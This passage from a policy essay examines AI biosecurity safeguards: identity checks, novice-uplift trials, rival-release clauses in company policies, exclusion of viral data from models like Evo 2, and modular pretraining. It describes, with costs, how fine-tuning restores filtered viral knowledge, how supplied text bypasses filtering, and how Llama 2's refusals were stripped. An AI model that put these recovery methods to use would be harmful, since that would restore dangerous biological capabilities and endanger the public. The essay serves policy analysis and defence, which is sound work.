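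Strict checks can reduce what a company sees. If Anthropic turns someone away before they have asked anything, it learns only that they applied, whereas it may learn what they are working on if it lets them use a weaker model under close watch, as it did with the five cases. Anthropic also sends restricted biology questions to a less capable model, which preserves some of that visibility as long as the user stays.

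### How much the models help in practice

The dispute matters less if AI gives attackers little real help. In an August 2025 study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss before its release to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, then compared it with other models. This version did less well than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" threshold for biological risk. It was perhaps slightly ahead of existing open models in biology, and OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss.

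*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's frontier closed model on a written test of hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. On that test, a user refused access to the closed model would have lost almost nothing by switching to an open one. But these results are for models from the summer of 2025, and both open and closed models have improved a great deal since.

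Trials with people address the question more directly. Two trials from early 2026 gave some novices AI models and others only the internet, a comparison that the Llama 2 hackathon lacked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covered work done at a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and on three of the four tests with an expert baseline they beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

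The laboratory results were much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but their data were also compatible with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

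*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing uplift estimates from such different settings, and recommends measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. Read separately, the two trials suggest that in mid-2025 AI already helped a lot with the thinking but only a little with the physical work. If that is still true, a novice's main obstacle is the laboratory work, and both the identity check and the open release matter less for novices than the debate about them suggests.

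That may no longer be true. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on each of its knowledge tests. SecureBio's scientists judged that the model gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, although the experts still had to supply judgement. An attacker who already has laboratory skills gains most from a model that reasons well, but neither trial recruited people with those skills. Neither trial assigned some participants to the best open-weight model and others to the best closed one. That comparison would be the most useful experiment to run now on this question, because it would supply real values for the 3% and the 4% in the worked example.

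### When a rival releases a comparable model

The companies have allowed for the possibility that a rival's release could make their safeguards pointless. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has said since April 2025 that the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

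The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that this would add little risk. It would then acknowledge the size of the total risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

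These clauses accept the circumvention argument in principle but require evidence about the rival's model. *BioTIER* notes that Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4.8 reflect evidence that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons, while the company's next threshold concerns experts and novel weapons. An open model could pass the lower threshold but remain well short of the higher one. A company might then have grounds to relax its rules for ordinary biology questions and still check the users of its strongest model.

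Anthropic still restricted Mythos to vetted biologists in November 2026, when Kimi K3 was already available. To justify a change under a clause of this kind, a company would have to test the rival's model as thoroughly as its own, with the safeguards removed. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 would not be enough because it, like BioTIER, did not check whether the model's answers were correct.

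## Removing dangerous data from training instead of checking users

Companies check the identities of biologists because their models have learned things that could help an attacker. A developer could instead leave that material out of the training data, which researchers call data exclusion or data filtering. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, where a user might unlock it. Data exclusion avoids this problem, so in principle the developer could publish the weights without checking users' identities. If every open-weight model were trained this way, someone a company had turned away would gain little by downloading one.

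### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

The best-known example is Evo 2, an AI model that the non-profit Arc Institute built with NVIDIA and several universities. It predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. Scientists can use it to judge which mutations are likely to cause disease, or to draft new sequences. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that the training data covered more than 128,000 genomes and that the team was sharing the weights, code and data.

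The Evo 2 team excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, including humans, other animals and plants). It did not want an open model to "disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses", according to the Evo 2 paper, as quoted in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025). The team kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, and researchers have since used Evo 2 to help design some of these. Such viruses might one day treat infections that are becoming resistant to antibiotics, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*.

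The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, similarly trained the model without sequences unique to viruses or sequences from the official Select Agents and Toxins List. They also disabled its ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

Excluding dangerous data from training affects only the models whose developers choose to do it. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 models of DNA and RNA and found several whose training data included a wide range of viruses. *Protein Set Transformer* describes another open model, whose developers kept its viral data and judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in it infect humans. A user who finds Evo 2 weak on human viruses can therefore try a different model, just as a user refused by Anthropic can. *ViroBench* also found that a small model retrained on diverse data outperformed its much larger original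 by 67.5%. This supports the idea that training data determines what a model can do with viruses, but it also means that someone with the right data doesn't need a large model.

### How much exclusion takes away

Properly measuring the effect of excluding data requires two models that differ only in their training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues made this comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). They trained models with the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, with and without viral proteins in the training data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models trained without viral proteins were worse at filling in missing parts of those proteins, and the gap grew with model size. Their performance on other proteins hardly changed.

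In one test, a model predicts how well each of a set of mutated proteins will work, and researchers compare its ranking with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Larger models usually score higher. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered models improved by 0.196 on viral proteins, while the filtered ones improved by 0.071, or 36% as much, with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. A developer who builds a bigger filtered model thus gets nearly the full benefit for ordinary biology but much less for viruses.

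Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, the retroviruses, which include HIV. At the largest model size, this was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that exclusion had worsened the mutation rankings. For the family that includes influenza, the rankings barely changed. The unfiltered models were best at predicting retrovirus sequences, which probably explains why exclusion reduced performance most there. ESM-2 models are fairly poor at viral proteins in general, and exclusion cannot remove an ability that a model would not have had anyway. The average result is therefore a weak guide to how well exclusion protects against a particular pandemic threat.

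### What fine-tuning restores

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive recovery, for a model with 3 billion parameters, cost $47–79 in computing time. Restoring the mutation rankings at that size took about a third as much computation. The retrained models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than their gain on viral ones.

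The cost of restoring a model rose with its size, roughly in proportion between the two largest models. If that trend continued, a model ten times as large would cost several hundred dollars to restore. The researchers think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but most biological AI models are small. Their estimate leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data. They consider this omission reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. They trained each model only once, and their tests measure skill with viral proteins, which falls short of the ability to cause harm.

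Two earlier studies tried to restore what Evo 2's developers had left out, and both only partly succeeded. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on some human viruses and tested it on others. When the test virus was a close relative of the training viruses, the model predicted its sequence as well as it predicted harmless DNA after less than an hour of fine-tuning on one high-end chip. With more distant relatives, the model improved by about 20% in one case, still short of that level, and did not improve significantly in another. The model's score for ranking mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 chip-hours, close to the score of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

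Wei and colleagues also found that filtering can leave hidden capabilities in a model. Without fine-tuning the filtered model Evo 2, they used its internal activity to predict the effects of mutations in human viruses about as well as they could with an unfiltered model. They first had to fit a simple statistical tool to laboratory measurements, so some of the information came from outside the model, but what Evo 2 had learned from other organisms was evidently useful for viruses it had never seen. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a later summary by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, adds that Evo 2's predictions remain far too weak for reliable misuse.

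Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 harmful human viruses. It became much better at predicting those 110, but on 12 others left out of the fine-tuning, it was not significantly better than a control version fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria. The team also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus, which it had not been trained on, escape immunity. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59 and a public tool built for the task scored about 0.8. The team had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could process at once, which may have hurt its performance, and they did not test its ability to generate sequences.

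These partial recoveries don't show that exclusion did lasting damage, because nobody knows how good Evo 2 would have been at human viruses if its developers had left them in the training data. The fine-tuned versions may already be close to that level. In April 2026, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black reported in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that someone with no biology background had largely reproduced the Black result with an AI coding agent. They judged the present risk low, however, because other public models already do better.

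### Filtering text

Removing a subject from text is harder than removing a list of genomes, because dangerous facts are scattered through ordinary documents. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the documents and others on a filtered set. Software flagged documents that contained terms from dual-use biology. The strictest filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8–9% of the total. A milder one used a small classifier to restore harmless documents in the final stage of training. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

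The researchers tested the models on questions about biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer got 46% right on the usual multiple-choice version, so a model could get many questions right without knowing the biology. On a stricter version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, the models trained on filtered data scored about as well as chance. Their scores fell less on multiple-choice questions.

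Earlier safeguards for open-weight models had failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning meant to defeat them. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of such training, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the excluded subjects. They also still lacked the excluded knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid the alternative safeguard the team tested.

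Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing this safeguard would cost less than $100. The two results are compatible because 300 million tokens, though a lot compared with what earlier safeguards could withstand, is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens on which the models originally trained. Fine-tuning on that many tokens takes close to ten hours on a single high-end chip, which costs about $50 at commercial rates. A full reversal may cost somewhat more, because O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resisting an attack of this length, the longest they tried, whereas Maiwald and colleagues treat it as enough to recover what was lost. The estimate also assumes that the attacker has suitable text ready and knows how to fine-tune a model. Even so, the price is below the $200 it cost to strip the refusals from Llama 2, a model ten times as large.

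Filtering training data also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models summaries of scientific papers along with the questions, and the models answered well. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. The researchers point out that a person who can search for the right document could read it without the model. That is reassuring when the user needs a single fact, but less so when a stronger model could combine dozens of papers and work out why an experiment failed. The study's models, with 6.9 billion parameters, are too weak to test that case.

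In 2025 Anthropic experimented with removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several companies had mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

More recently, Moonshot cut hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without these measures. It still beat its predecessor. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would advance the limit of cyber capabilities, which is a marginal-risk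 standard.

Moonshot does not appear to have done the same for biology, since press coverage of the release describes only the cyber measures. The cyber result is also not an especially encouraging precedent for biology, because Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at programming, and much of that skill is also useful for hacking. Biology has the same difficulty wherever vaccine research and weapons research require the same skills.

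### Recovery needs the missing data

All of these fine-tuning attacks needed data on the excluded subject. If attackers could not get that data, the effect of exclusion would last much longer. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this approach. When they excluded only some virus families, their models got worse mainly at those and stayed about as good at the rest, which suggests that a model cannot easily make up for missing data by learning from other viruses. Data is also much harder to replace than computing power. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure model, cost about $1 million to train, while the public database it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work.

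Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose to control such data at the source. They sort biological data into five levels according to how much it could help a model acquire dangerous abilities. The lowest level contains the vast majority of data and would stay open. Higher levels cover data on viruses that threaten animals or people, and the highest covers variants with enhanced pandemic potential. The controls become stricter with each level:

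| Level | Access |
|---|---|
| 0 | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | Managed access, with logs of who uses the data |
| 2 | Only researchers with an accredited identity |
| 3 | Approval of the specific use |
| 4 | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would run their code on the data inside a secure computing environment and could take out only results that had been checked. An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as to scientists with government grants. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. The restrictions would lift for a pathogen causing a major outbreak, when rapid sharing matters most.

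Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such controls would make it safer to publish models openly. But from level 2 upwards, the controls depend on verifying scientists' identities, so the identity check moves from the model to the data. The check may be easier to enforce there, because far fewer people need detailed measurements of dangerous viruses than need an AI model.

The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not affect the public sequences that researchers used to restore the filtered protein models and Evo 2. It would also do little if other countries published similar data freely. And it assumes that the most dangerous abilities require detailed laboratory measurements, although, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If future models can learn those abilities from sequences that are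 already public, restricting new measurements will achieve much less.

Righetti and colleagues support restricting the data, but they think developers of powerful biological AI models should not rely on filtering alone and should also offer trusted access to users whose identities they have verified. This would be a large change, because most developers in the field publish their models for anyone to download.

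### One model in two versions

Excluding dangerous data from training most hinders the people who study dangerous viruses in order to stop them. Black and colleagues note that a model that is weak in virology may be less useful for designing vaccines, particularly in an epidemic. These researchers need a model trained on the excluded data, but training a separate one for them could double the cost.

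*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to produce versions of a model with and without sensitive knowledge from a single training run. The method adds small modules to a neural network, one for each sensitive subject. When the network trains on virology, the virology module always learns from the text, while the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the module. A company could switch the module on only for verified users, or delete it before publishing the weights.

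The team tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. With the modules off, a model of 800 million parameters did about as badly on the removed subjects as models trained on filtered data, and it kept nearly all of its general ability. Producing five versions by filtering would have taken five training runs. The method also worked better than filtering when labels were imperfect, which matters because any real filter will miss some documents. When only half of the training data had labels, filtering left the model as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. Using modules instead reduced this to 60%, and some of the remaining ability probably reflects general skill with language.

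O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for closed models that uses a weakness of exclusion. A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, so a company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only when a trusted user is asking.

Both arrangements need an identity check to decide who gets the full version, and they could also make that check more effective. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 3% chance of success with an open model and 4% with a closed one, so turning away 1,000 attackers prevented 10 successful attacks. If leaving the dangerous data out of training lowered the open model's figure to 2%, the same check would prevent 20. This works only if all the strongest open models leave the data out, since an attacker would choose one that did not.

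The approach also requires the removed knowledge to stay removed, and there is little evidence that it does. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing subjects with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien's team used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of what they removed. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, and they have not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They think no method may be able to cleanly separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge where the two overlap heavily.
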